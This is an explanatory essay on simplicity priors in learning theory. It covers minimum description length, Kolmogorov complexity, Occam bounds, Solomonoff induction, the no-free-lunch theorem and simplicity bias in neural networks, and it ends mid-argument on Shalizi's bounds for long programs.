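# Are simplicity priors justified when the truth is complex, and should we expect simple mechanisms inside learned systems?

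## What it means for a learner to prefer simple hypotheses

A simplicity prior is a weighting of the possible answers to a learning problem, set before the learner sees any data, that favours simpler answers. It is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations when both fit. Statisticians deliberately build such preferences into their methods, mainly to avoid mistaking noise for pattern. Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, appear to have a similar preference even though nobody programmed it in. Many people who argue about AI go further and reason that if training favours simple solutions, a trained network should work in some fairly simple way inside.

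Much of what AI systems learn, such as the grammar of a language or the look of a face, does not seem simple. This is an objection both to preferring simple hypotheses and to expecting simple mechanisms inside learned systems. To judge this objection, we need definitions, because researchers use "simple" to mean at least four different things.

### Ten points, a line and a curve

Ten points on a graph climb unevenly from the lower left to the upper right. A straight line passes close to all of them but hits almost none exactly. A ninth-degree polynomial, a curve built from powers of x up to x⁹, can pass exactly through all ten, because any n points with different x-values lie on some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less. However, that curve may swing a long way up and down between the points.

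Most people would draw the straight line rather than the wiggly curve. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses nearly the same example and reports that such a curve usually fits the first sample very well but lands far from a second sample from the same source, because its bends follow random variation in the first. He would pick a third-degree curve, which is between the two in complexity and has a small error. This supports preferring modest hypotheses, but it doesn't settle what to do when the learner has reason to think that the true relation is wiggly. The learner then knows that the line is false, so drawing it looks like a mistake.

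The *target function* is the true relation between inputs and outputs, which the learner is trying to find. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for it, such as the line y = 2x + 1. The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidates the learner can choose from, such as all straight lines or all polynomials up to the ninth degree. A *prior* assigns weight to the hypotheses in that class before the learner sees any data, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to the simple ones.

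The same choice comes up when the output is a label instead of a height. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, imagines an underwater camera used to count the seabass swimming past. Software reduces each picture to a point in a square, based on the size of the main object and the brightness. A hypothesis is a border dividing the square into seabass and everything else, and it can be straight or bend to fit every unusual example. The *training error* of a hypothesis is the share of the example pictures that it gets wrong. Its *generalization error*, or true error, is the probability that it gets a new picture from the same source wrong. The learner can measure the training error, but the goal is a low true error, and a border that bends to fit every example can have a training error of zero and still do badly on new pictures.

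### The price of a hypothesis in bits

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen first published in 1978, turns the choice between line and curve into arithmetic. It rests on the observation that any regularity in data lets someone write the data down more briefly. Imagine sending the ten points to a friend who already has the x-values. One way is to send a hypothesis, and then whatever corrections the friend needs to recover the heights exactly. The cost of the message is

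L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis h, and L(D | h) is the number of bits that describe the data D to someone who already has h. The learner picks the hypothesis with the smallest total.

Suppose each height and each polynomial coefficient takes 10 bits to write down. Without a hypothesis, the ten heights take 100 bits. A line has two coefficients, so it takes 20 bits. If every point lies within a few squares of the line, so that its deviation has only eight possible values, each correction takes 3 bits and the ten corrections take 30. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it takes 100 bits, but it needs no corrections.

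| What the sender describes | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the ten points, given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heights alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The line | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| The curve through every point | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The true curve, if the truth is of ninth degree | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The curve through every point costs as much as the raw data. It has replaced ten numbers with ten other numbers and compressed nothing. (In practice its coefficients would need more than 10 bits each to hit the points exactly, so the real comparison is worse.)

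In the last row, the target function really is a ninth-degree curve, and correcting for a little measurement noise takes 1 bit per point. MDL still selects the line, at 50 bits against 110, because ten points are too few for the curve's better fit to offset the bits needed to describe its ten coefficients. With n points, the line takes 20 + 3n bits and the true curve takes 100 + n, so they tie at 40 points. At 1,000 points, the line takes 3,020 bits and the true curve 1,100, so MDL selects the curve. A learner can therefore follow MDL without believing that real relationships are linear.

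The corrections have a natural code length. If a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the sensible code uses −log₂ of an outcome's probability, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. The code length of the hypothesis itself is harder to defend. Ten bits per coefficient was an arbitrary choice, and the sender and the friend could instead agree beforehand that the single bit "1" stands for one particular ninth-degree curve. Grünwald concedes that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, and that the procedure is then in danger of becoming arbitrary.

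### The shortest program

One response is to use the most general code available, a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full. The third is random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a good code compresses it to roughly 7,200 bits. For a function, K is the length of the shortest program that returns the correct output for every input.

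This still leaves a choice of language. Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a prior over all computable patterns, and then Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, each found in the 1960s that this choice has only a limited effect on K. To run a program from language A in language B, you can write an interpreter for A in B and append the program. The shortest program for an object in B is therefore longer than the shortest in A by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. This result is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that the two values of K differ by at most c for every object.

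The constant can be large, however. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes, it adds only 0.01% to a shortest program of a billion bits, but it is far larger than the difference between two hypotheses of 1,000 and 5,000 bits, so a change of language can reverse their order. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the result depends on whether the languages or the data are chosen first. If two languages are fixed and the data sequence then grows, the two complexities per symbol converge. But for any fixed sequence, languages can be chosen that make the gap between the two complexities arbitrarily large. The theorem is therefore of little help to a learner with a small sample. K also can't be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Working versions of MDL use weaker languages, such as the list of coefficients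 above, in which a computer can find the shortest description.

### A guarantee for short hypotheses

Compression gives a learner a way to trade fit against length, but not a reason to expect that the trade will help it predict new data. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1987) provided one by showing that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that agrees with all the examples also predicts well.

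Kearns and Vazirani give the proof in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. A hypothesis is bad if its true error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^1,000 hypotheses of 1,000 bits, so the chance that any bad one among them gets all m examples right is at most 2^1,000 × (1 − ε)^m. With enough examples, this bound becomes very small even though 2^1,000 is enormous. For example, with 100,000 examples, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that every 1,000-bit hypothesis that makes no training mistakes has a true error below 0.7 per cent.

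Useful hypotheses usually make some mistakes and can be any length, and the general version of the theorem covers both. The derivation in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) starts with a *description language*, a code for writing hypotheses as strings of bits, in which no description is the beginning of another. The length of a hypothesis h in this language is its *description length*, written |h|, and h gets the weight 2^(−|h|). A 10-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis about one in a million. These weights add up to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out some description, the chance of ending on h is exactly 2^(−|h|), and the chances of separate outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

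Now take a single hypothesis that the learner has named in advance. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its training error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Allow a total risk of failure δ for the whole language, and hand each hypothesis the share δ × 2^(−|h|) of that risk. Solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the language satisfies

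true error ≤ training error + √[ (|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ].

If δ is 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits contributes 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. With 100,000 examples, the margin is √(697 / 200,000), or about 0.06. If such a hypothesis gets 10 per cent of the training examples wrong, it will get at most about 16 per cent of new ones wrong.

Lowering the risk from one in twenty to one in a million raises the margin only from 0.0590 to 0.0595. The length of the hypothesis matters much more. A hypothesis of 100,000 bits, on the same 100,000 examples, has a margin of 0.59, which is no useful guarantee because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. Getting the margin back to 0.06 takes about 10 million examples, so a hypothesis a hundred times as long needs a hundred times the data. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores every training example and gives a fixed answer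 to any other input. If each input has 20 bits and each label has one, the table for 100,000 examples takes 2.1 million bits. Its training error is zero, but its margin is 2.7, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1.

The derivation requires that the examples come independently from one source and that the weights be set before the learner sees them, but it does not assume that the target function is simple. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because the weights need not express anyone's belief about what is true. They divide the allowed probability of a bound failing among the candidates. In one of Langford's examples, a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If that forecaster was the only candidate, its true error lies between 0.26 and 0.50, at 90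 per cent confidence. If the learner had given it only a tenth of the weight and kept the rest for rivals, the range widens to between 0.22 and 0.54, because the bounds must then allow for the learner's choice among candidates.

The budget can follow any language. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise the objection that another language could give the long hypothesis a string of length 3 and the short one a string of length 100,000, which would reverse the preference. They reply that both bounds are valid as long as the learner picked the language before seeing the data. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner picks the language afterwards to give a favoured hypothesis a short string.

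The bound is also only an upper limit on error. A very long hypothesis may still predict very well, but the learner has to find that out another way, such as by testing it on fresh examples. A better proof cannot remove the penalty for length in every case. Langford constructs learning problems in which the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes does as badly as the bound allows, nearly as often as the bound allows.

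MDL and the Occam bound both favor short hypotheses, but the bound penalizes length much more heavily. Suppose again that there are 100,000 examples, and compare a hypothesis of almost no length with one of 1,000 bits. In a two-part code, identifying one mistake among 100,000 examples takes about 17 bits, so if mistakes are rare, the longer hypothesis gives a shorter total code once it removes about 60 of them. Under the bound, the longer hypothesis raises the margin from 0.004 to 0.059, so it has to remove about 5,500 mistakes to be preferred. A preference for simplicity is thus a matter of degree, and there is an argument for the stronger preference. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) shows that if the weight on length grows with the square root of the number of examples, which is roughly the balance in the bound,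 the learner is guaranteed to predict at least as well as any hypothesis in its language, given enough data.

None of this requires a small hypothesis class. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) applies the same kind of bound to modern neural networks and notes that it holds even when the class contains every possible program, provided the learned hypothesis fits the data well and has low complexity.

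### Four things that people call simple

A *function* is a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of what does the pairing. The function that takes a year and returns "leap" or "not leap" is simple because it has a short description: every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. Judea Pearl took this approach in 1978, defining the complexity of a hypothesis as the complexity of the simplest sentence that represents it in a given language. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the definition and objects that it is only as good as the language, since for any simple hypothesis someone can design a language that makes it complex.

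A *class of functions* is simple if its members, taken together, can fit few patterns. This is called having low capacity, and a common measure of capacity is the VC dimension. A class can be simple even if every function in it is complicated. For example, three complicated polynomials of degree 100 form a class of very low capacity, because three hypotheses can produce at most three different labellings of any set of points. Sterkenburg regards capacity as the more robust notion of simplicity, because it does not change when someone redescribes the hypotheses. People who call quadratic curves simpler than cubic ones often switch between talking about a single curve, such as 5x² + 4x + 3, and the whole family.

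Different *programs* can compute the same function. One leap-year program applies the rule, while another looks up the year in a table of 400 stored answers, which is enough because the pattern repeats every 400 years. The function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, doesn't depend on which program is running, because K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A trained neural network is like one of these programs. Its *internals*, or mechanism, are the particular computation that turns its inputs into outputs, and many other computations would give identical outputs.

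Last, an *explanation* can be simple in the sense that a person can follow it. This kind of simplicity tracks program length rather badly. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Occam's Razor*, compares two explanations of lightning, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the anger of Thor. Thor is much easier to explain to a person, who already knows what anger is and probably doesn't know calculus. But Maxwell's equations are far shorter as a computer program, because a program for Thor has to simulate an entire emotional mind. The leap-year table is also easy to follow, even for a child, though it is the longer of the two programs.

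The Occam bound requires only that the function have a short description in a language the learner chose beforehand. The guarantee holds even if the machine that makes the predictions is very complicated. So the objection that the subject matter is complex raises two questions, whether a simplicity prior is justified and whether to expect simple mechanisms inside the learned system. An answer to one does not settle the other.

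The first question is whether a learner does well to prefer simple hypotheses when the target function is itself complex. The ten points suggest that it sometimes does. The philosophical paper *Ockham Random* accepts that simpler theories can predict better even when everyone knows that the truth is complicated, though it then treats those theories as instruments rather than as descriptions of the world. But if a target takes 100,000 bits to describe, a learner whose hypotheses are always shorter than that will never represent it exactly. The second question is how likely a network that has learned a simple function is to compute it with a simple internal mechanism.

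## The view that simple hypotheses are likelier because the world has structure

One reason to prefer simple hypotheses is that they may be true more often. On this view, the weights in a simplicity prior are degrees of belief, whereas the Occam bound uses them only to divide up an allowance for error. The argument is that the world follows rules that apply again and again. A short rule that fits the data is probably one of them, while a long rule that fits equally well is more likely to fit by accident. The complexity of a subject like language is not in itself an objection to this view, because a small set of rules can produce a lot of complicated-looking data.

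Solomonoff gave this view its most general form in 1964, with one prior for every prediction problem.

### A prior over every program

Solomonoff's predictor reads a sequence of bits and, before each new bit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that we can recast any problem of learning from data as predicting how a sequence continues.

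The prior extends the weights of the Occam bound to every program that a universal computer can run, so a program of length l gets the weight 2^(−l), the chance that fair coin tosses would spell it out. The prior probability of a sequence x, written M(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data so far, a 20-bit program that outputs 1 next and a 23-bit program that outputs 0 next. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 8/9. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight. (In reality infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence, but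 the arithmetic works the same way.) *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, presents the method as a compromise between Occam's razor and the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

### What a complex source costs

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns, and put a number on how quickly. Call the process that generates the bits the source, μ. It may be a program that prints the digits of π, or a biased coin, or anything else that gives each next bit a definite probability. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Before each bit, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, and square it. Average this over the sequences that the source might produce, and add it up over all predictions, without end. In the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction,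 Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the theorem is that for any computable source

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347 on average. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so on average at most about 34,700 predictions are that far off, however long the sequence runs. That is at most 0.35 per cent of the first ten million predictions.

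The proof relies on the source being one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). M therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Sterkenburg shows in *Solomonoff induction* that a mixture never needs more than −log₂ w extra bits to encode the data, compared with a hypothesis of weight w. Here that is about K(μ) bits, which a standard inequality converts into a bound on squared error by multiplying by ln 2 / 2.

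The proof requires the source μ to be computable, but it doesn't require K(μ) to be small. The source's complexity only sets a limit on the total squared error made in learning it. That limit is 347,000 for a source of a million bits and 347 million for one of a billion bits. Some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose a source prints the recorded results of 1,000 coin tosses and then prints zeros forever. A learner who doesn't know the results can do no better on average than to give each a probability of one half, for a squared error of 0.25 per toss and 250 in all. The theorem's limit for a source of this length is only slightly over 347, so no other method could improve on it by more than about 30 per cent.

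*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* counts wrong guesses instead of squared errors. On a computable sequence with no randomness, Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses. If the source is noisy, even someone who knows it exactly will keep making some errors. The number of extra errors the predictor makes grows only with the square root of these unavoidable errors. When the unavoidable errors increase from 10,000 to a million, the extra errors increase about tenfold.

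This is a good answer to the worry that a simplicity prior shuts out complex truths, but it doesn't establish that simple truths are more common. Simple patterns would turn up more often if the world worked like a universal computer running random programs, but natural processes may be much less flexible than that. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines more limited systems, in which some simple patterns are rare. For one of them, a finite-state transducer (a machine with a small fixed memory), predictions based on complexity were right only 63 per cent of the time on uniformly sampled patterns. The paper concludes that the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses still holds in such systems but is somewhat weaker.

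### Weights that have to add up

Another argument for short hypotheses needs no assumption about how the world works. If a prior is *proper*, its weights add up to 1, so at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of one in a million or more. A description language can express infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many of any given length. Beyond some length, then, every hypothesis weighs less than one in a million, and there is a similar cutoff for any smaller weight. Anyone who spreads belief over infinitely many hypotheses must therefore eventually favour shorter ones.

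But "eventually" may mean only at very great lengths. A prior could give every hypothesis shorter than 10,000 bits a weight of 2^(−20,000), give every hypothesis of exactly 10,000 bits a weight of 2^(−10,001), and spread the remainder, a little under half, over the longer ones. This prior is proper, yet it gives each 10,000-bit hypothesis more weight than any shorter one. The argument rules out only a preference for length that continues for ever. A proper prior can still rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order, including the ones people actually compare, say one of 1,000 bits and one of 5,000.

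The argument is stronger for a learner with no opinion about how long the true hypothesis is. There are about twice as many candidates of 1,001 bits as of 1,000 bits, so if both lengths get the same total weight, each 1,001-bit candidate gets about half as much as each 1,000-bit one. This preference for shorter hypotheses comes entirely from the number of rivals that each long hypothesis has. It is also compatible with near certainty that the truth is long. A learner can put 99 per cent of the total weight on hypotheses of more than 1,000 bits and still give each 10-bit hypothesis far more weight than each of those. The counting argument therefore supports the claim that each simple hypothesis is likelier than each complex one, but not the claim that the truth is probably simple.

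### The charge of circularity

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument from Solomonoff's theorem to Occam's razor and concludes that it does not justify the razor. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictor favours simple continuations and converges on the truth, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

The objection rests on a result by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. A source is *effective* if, roughly, a computer can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. One can build a predictor by giving every effective source some positive weight, using a rule that is also effective, and averaging their predictions. The predictors built this way are exactly Solomonoff's predictors, one for each choice of universal computer. So saying that such a predictor favours compressible sequences is equivalent to saying that it assumes an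 effective source. Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in, after all", because the argument for Occam's razor then amounts to the claim that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

The same kind of guarantee holds for any list of hypotheses with any weights, and the limit on total prediction error in learning a source depends only on that source's weight. A learner who starts with a weight of one half on a particular million-bit source will have a total error of at most 0.35 in learning it. If the same learner gave a certain ten-bit source a weight of 2^(−1,000), the total error for that source may reach 347. Solomonoff's prior guarantees low error for short programs because he gave them large weights. A justification of Occam's razor would have to show that they deserve those weights.

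A defender can reply that computability is a very mild assumption. It is milder than almost any that working statisticians make, and Rathmanner and Hutter think one can argue that Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of formalizing optimal induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg answers that computability is still an assumption about nature, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't bound by the computability limits that bind statisticians.

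One could instead apply the restriction to learners, since any method that people can use must run on a computer. But Solomonoff's predictor can't run on a computer, so it can't be defended as the best usable method. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no predictor can both run on a computer and learn every computable sequence. For any predictor that does run, one can compute its prediction at each step and output whichever bit it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. The sequence isn't especially complex either, since its program needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines.

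People can run only approximations, and the guarantee does not carry over to them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different computable approximations need not come to agree with each other. Sterkenburg adds that for any working method, one can choose a universal computer that makes the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out very little. If simple hypotheses deserve more weight, the reason must lie elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is the data that learners encounter in practice.

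### No free lunch, and the reply from compression

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Schaffer proved in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996, shows why some such reason is needed. Every learner does exactly as well as chance on inputs it hasn't seen, when its performance is averaged over all possible labellings.

Four inputs with yes-or-no labels can be labelled in 16 ways. Suppose a learner is given the first three labels, all "yes". Two of the 16 labellings fit, and they differ only on the fourth input, so any prediction for that input is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true for any other three labels. Averaged over all 16 labellings, a learner that predicts the pattern will continue scores 50 per cent, and so does one that always predicts it will break.

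Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem averages over the wrong labellings. Under that average, someone who has seen a million 1s in a row would have to regard 0 and 1 as equally likely to come next. Almost all the labellings are patternless. There are so few short programs that at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits, and each further bit of saving halves the fraction. They also prove a version of the theorem showing that, if the labels are random, almost certainly no classifier can save many more bits in encoding them than it takes to describe the classifier. On a million random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can save at most about 1 per cent. The theorem is therefore about incompressible data, and the question is whether real data are incompressible.

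Possible datasets are not all equally likely. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it, while the same data in shuffled order took 836.7 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. If every text dataset the size of the review collection were equally likely, the chance of getting one that compresses as well would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987).

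That number is less impressive than it sounds, because very slight structure is enough to produce one like it. A billion tosses of a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time compress by only 0.03 per cent, or about 288,000 bits, yet the chance that tosses of a fair coin would compress as far is below one in 10^86,000. The comparison with the shuffled data is more informative. Restoring the original order cuts the compressed size of the reviews by more than half, but that of the speech by only about 14 per cent.

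For a learner, it matters more whether the *labels* can be predicted from the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training networks on tables of data from various fields and using the networks' predictions to encode the labels. Even counting the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code, the full message was much shorter than a direct listing of the labels for most of the tables. They then rearranged such tables, on subjects like airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the design should have been a handicap. The networks still predicted well, and an Occam-type guarantee based on their compressed size nearly matched their measured error. This is better evidence for the view than the file sizes are, since it suggests that unrelated subjects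 share a kind of structure that one learner can exploit.

### Language models and simple sequences

If data tend to be simple, it helps if learners favour simplicity too. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether language models, which assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text, do so. They listed the number sequences generated by short expressions built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave sequences probabilities that fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller versions did.

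GPT-3's preference may simply reflect the enormous amount of text it was trained on. The researchers also tested untrained models, using an easier task. They set the parameters of GPT-2, an earlier model, at random, had it generate strings of two symbols, and measured each string's complexity by the length of its repeating block. The string 0000000000 has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Among strings of length 10, the untrained models produced repetitive ones more often than expected by chance.

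With strings of length 100, the effect almost vanishes. Random strings had a mean complexity of 98.36, and strings from the untrained models had means of 97.99 to 98.00. The difference is only about a third of one unit, though with 100,000 strings per model it is far too consistent to be chance. The trained versions of GPT-2 had means between 46 and 61, so nearly all of the preference in this experiment came from training on text. Other experiments find a much stronger bias in untrained networks of other kinds ("Whether trained neural networks prefer simple functions").

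### One learner for many problems

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues for a *soft inductive bias*, which allows every hypothesis but penalizes the complicated ones more. Practitioners have often taken the no-free-lunch theorem to support the opposite policy of designing a separate learner for each problem.

Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as a constant term of the same size. As with MDL, the learner fits a straight line when that is enough and a more complex curve only when the data require it. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial with fifteenth-degree polynomials with and without the penalty, using three target functions of different complexity and training sets of many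 sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both of the others throughout.

Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with image classifiers. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on small datasets, and ViT-B/16 is a large one that does better on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. They blended the two networks' outputs and penalized the larger one's share.

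| Accuracy on new images (per cent) | CIFAR-10 (small dataset) | CIFAR-100 (small dataset) | ImageNet (large dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Blend, with a penalty on ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The blend matched the better network on two datasets and fell three points short on the third. Even choosing among far more learners takes little expert judgement. The researchers calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 fresh examples and picks the best, there is an over 99 per cent probability that the winner's score is off by less than 3.4 percentage points.

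Wilson's explanation for all this is that networks and naturally occurring data both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. That would also explain why one design, the transformer, has displaced specialised systems for images, speech and text. He cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues as an example of a guarantee based on simplicity. They compressed a network with millions of parameters and used Solomonoff-style weights in the Occam bound to prove, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6 per cent. But neither the polynomial's success nor the guarantee depends on the world being simple, so only the datasets can support the claim that it is. The penalised polynomial also did well when the target was a complicated curve, and Wilson notes that the hypotheses weighted in the bound need not include the true one.

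### Whether datasets are a fair sample of the world

People collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and they tend to drop a prediction task when nothing works on it, so those datasets are not a random sample of everything that happens. Reviews and recorded speech are unusual even among human products, because the people who produced them were trying to be understood. Benchmark photographs have labels that a person could assign at a glance. We would find plenty of structure in such data even if most of the world had little.

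Goldblum and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they can't be sure their observations hold for all datasets, since no one can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real-world data. They also argue that, in practice, it doesn't matter if a learner fails on problems that nobody wants to solve. That is reasonable for an engineer, because if people choose the next problem the way they chose the last thousand, a preference that worked on those will probably work again. But this is still an inference from past cases to future ones, so it could not persuade someone who doubted induction altogether. It also supports only the claim that the problems people choose to pose have structure, which is narrower than the claim that the world does.

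Data can also have structure without being simple. After compression, the Amazon reviews still take up more than three billion bits. That figure is only an upper limit on their complexity, probably a loose one, and much of it may be detail that no learner could predict or would need to. But the source could still take hundreds of millions of bits to describe. The compression results show that the data have patterns, which is enough reason to favour some hypothesis with a pattern over a table of arbitrary answers, but not to favour a hypothesis of 1,000 bits over one of 5,000 when both fit.

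## The view that simplicity carries no weight of its own

If a 1,000-bit hypothesis and a 5,000-bit hypothesis fit the same data equally well, sceptics about simplicity see no reason to trust the first more just because it is shorter. They mostly accept the Occam bound, but they deny that it favours simple hypotheses as such. The proof depends on how the learner divided its trust among the candidates, and on whether it did so before seeing the data. If a simple hypothesis does deserve more trust in a particular case, the sceptics think the reason is prior knowledge of the subject.

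### One pair of hypotheses in two languages

Hypotheses A and B each get 5 per cent of 1,000 training examples wrong. In one description language, A's description is 1 bit long and B's is 20 bits. A second language swaps those two descriptions and leaves all the others unchanged. At 95 per cent confidence, the Occam bound gives A a margin of 4.7 percentage points and B a margin of 9.4 in the first language, and the reverse in the second.

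| Language | Upper limit on A's true error | Upper limit on B's true error |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 bit, B takes 20 | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| A takes 20 bits, B takes 1 | 14.4% | 9.7% |

Each row gives a valid guarantee for a learner who adopted that language beforehand. The rows don't contradict each other, because the figures are only upper limits and both hypotheses might have a true error of 6 per cent. But one learner will prefer A and the other B, even though both use the same evidence and theorem.

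Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude in *Understanding Machine Learning* that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". They describe choosing a language as a weak form of committing to a hypothesis. A learner who names a single hypothesis in advance gets a margin of 4.3 points here, however complicated that hypothesis is. Choosing a language spreads the commitment over many hypotheses, with most of it going to those with short descriptions in that language.

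The learner has to commit to a language before seeing the data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that every hypothesis has a true error of 50 per cent, and the learner tries a million unrelated 20-bit hypotheses on 1,000 examples. The luckiest hypothesis will get only about 42 per cent of them wrong. At 20 bits, the bound correctly puts its true error at no more than 52 per cent. If the learner then switches to a language in which this hypothesis takes 1 bit, the bound drops to 47 per cent, which is below the true error.

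Length also varies between ordinary notations, so dismissing the swapped language as a trick doesn't solve the problem. Nor is the shortest notation always the best for learning. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, mention a case from logic. Suppose a rule accepts anything that meets all ten conditions on at least one of three lists, so that it mentions 30 conditions. The same rule can be written as a series of requirements that must all be met, each offering a choice of three conditions, one from each list, but this takes 1,000 requirements and 3,000 conditions. Yet finding a rule of the short form that agrees with a set of examples is as hard as a colouring problem for which nobody knows a fast general method, while finding one of the long form is easy. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore see dependence on the language as a real feature of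 learning, not a defect of the theory. That seems right, but it means that a learner may have to choose a language for reasons unrelated to which hypotheses are likely to be true.

### Few hypotheses, not simple ones

Short hypotheses do well under the Occam bound because there are few of them. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that only their small number matters, so if a learner considers few hypotheses, they can be arbitrarily complicated. Keinath-Esmail and Louis find much the same view in Judea Pearl's 1978 paper, on which the Occam theorem builds. Pearl wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

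In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible classification rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs. Even for m = 5, the rule's number has 2,185 digits. With 100 examples, there are 25 such rules, one for each prime below 100. A rule with a true error of 10 per cent or more gets all 100 examples right with a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The chance that any of the 25 does so is therefore at most about 1 in 1,500. The same bound would apply to the 25 shortest rules, so a perfect score is as good a sign for one of these long rules as it would be for one of the shortest.

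An obvious reply is that these rules aren't really complex. "Rule number m^(m^m), with m = 5" is a short description, so the rule's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Shalizi points out that a random selection of rules would work just as well, provided it was equally sparse. A defender of simplicity could still say that 5 bits are enough to pick out one rule from a list of 25. This preserves the link between short descriptions and good guarantees, but only by counting a hypothesis as simple because the learner put it on a short list.

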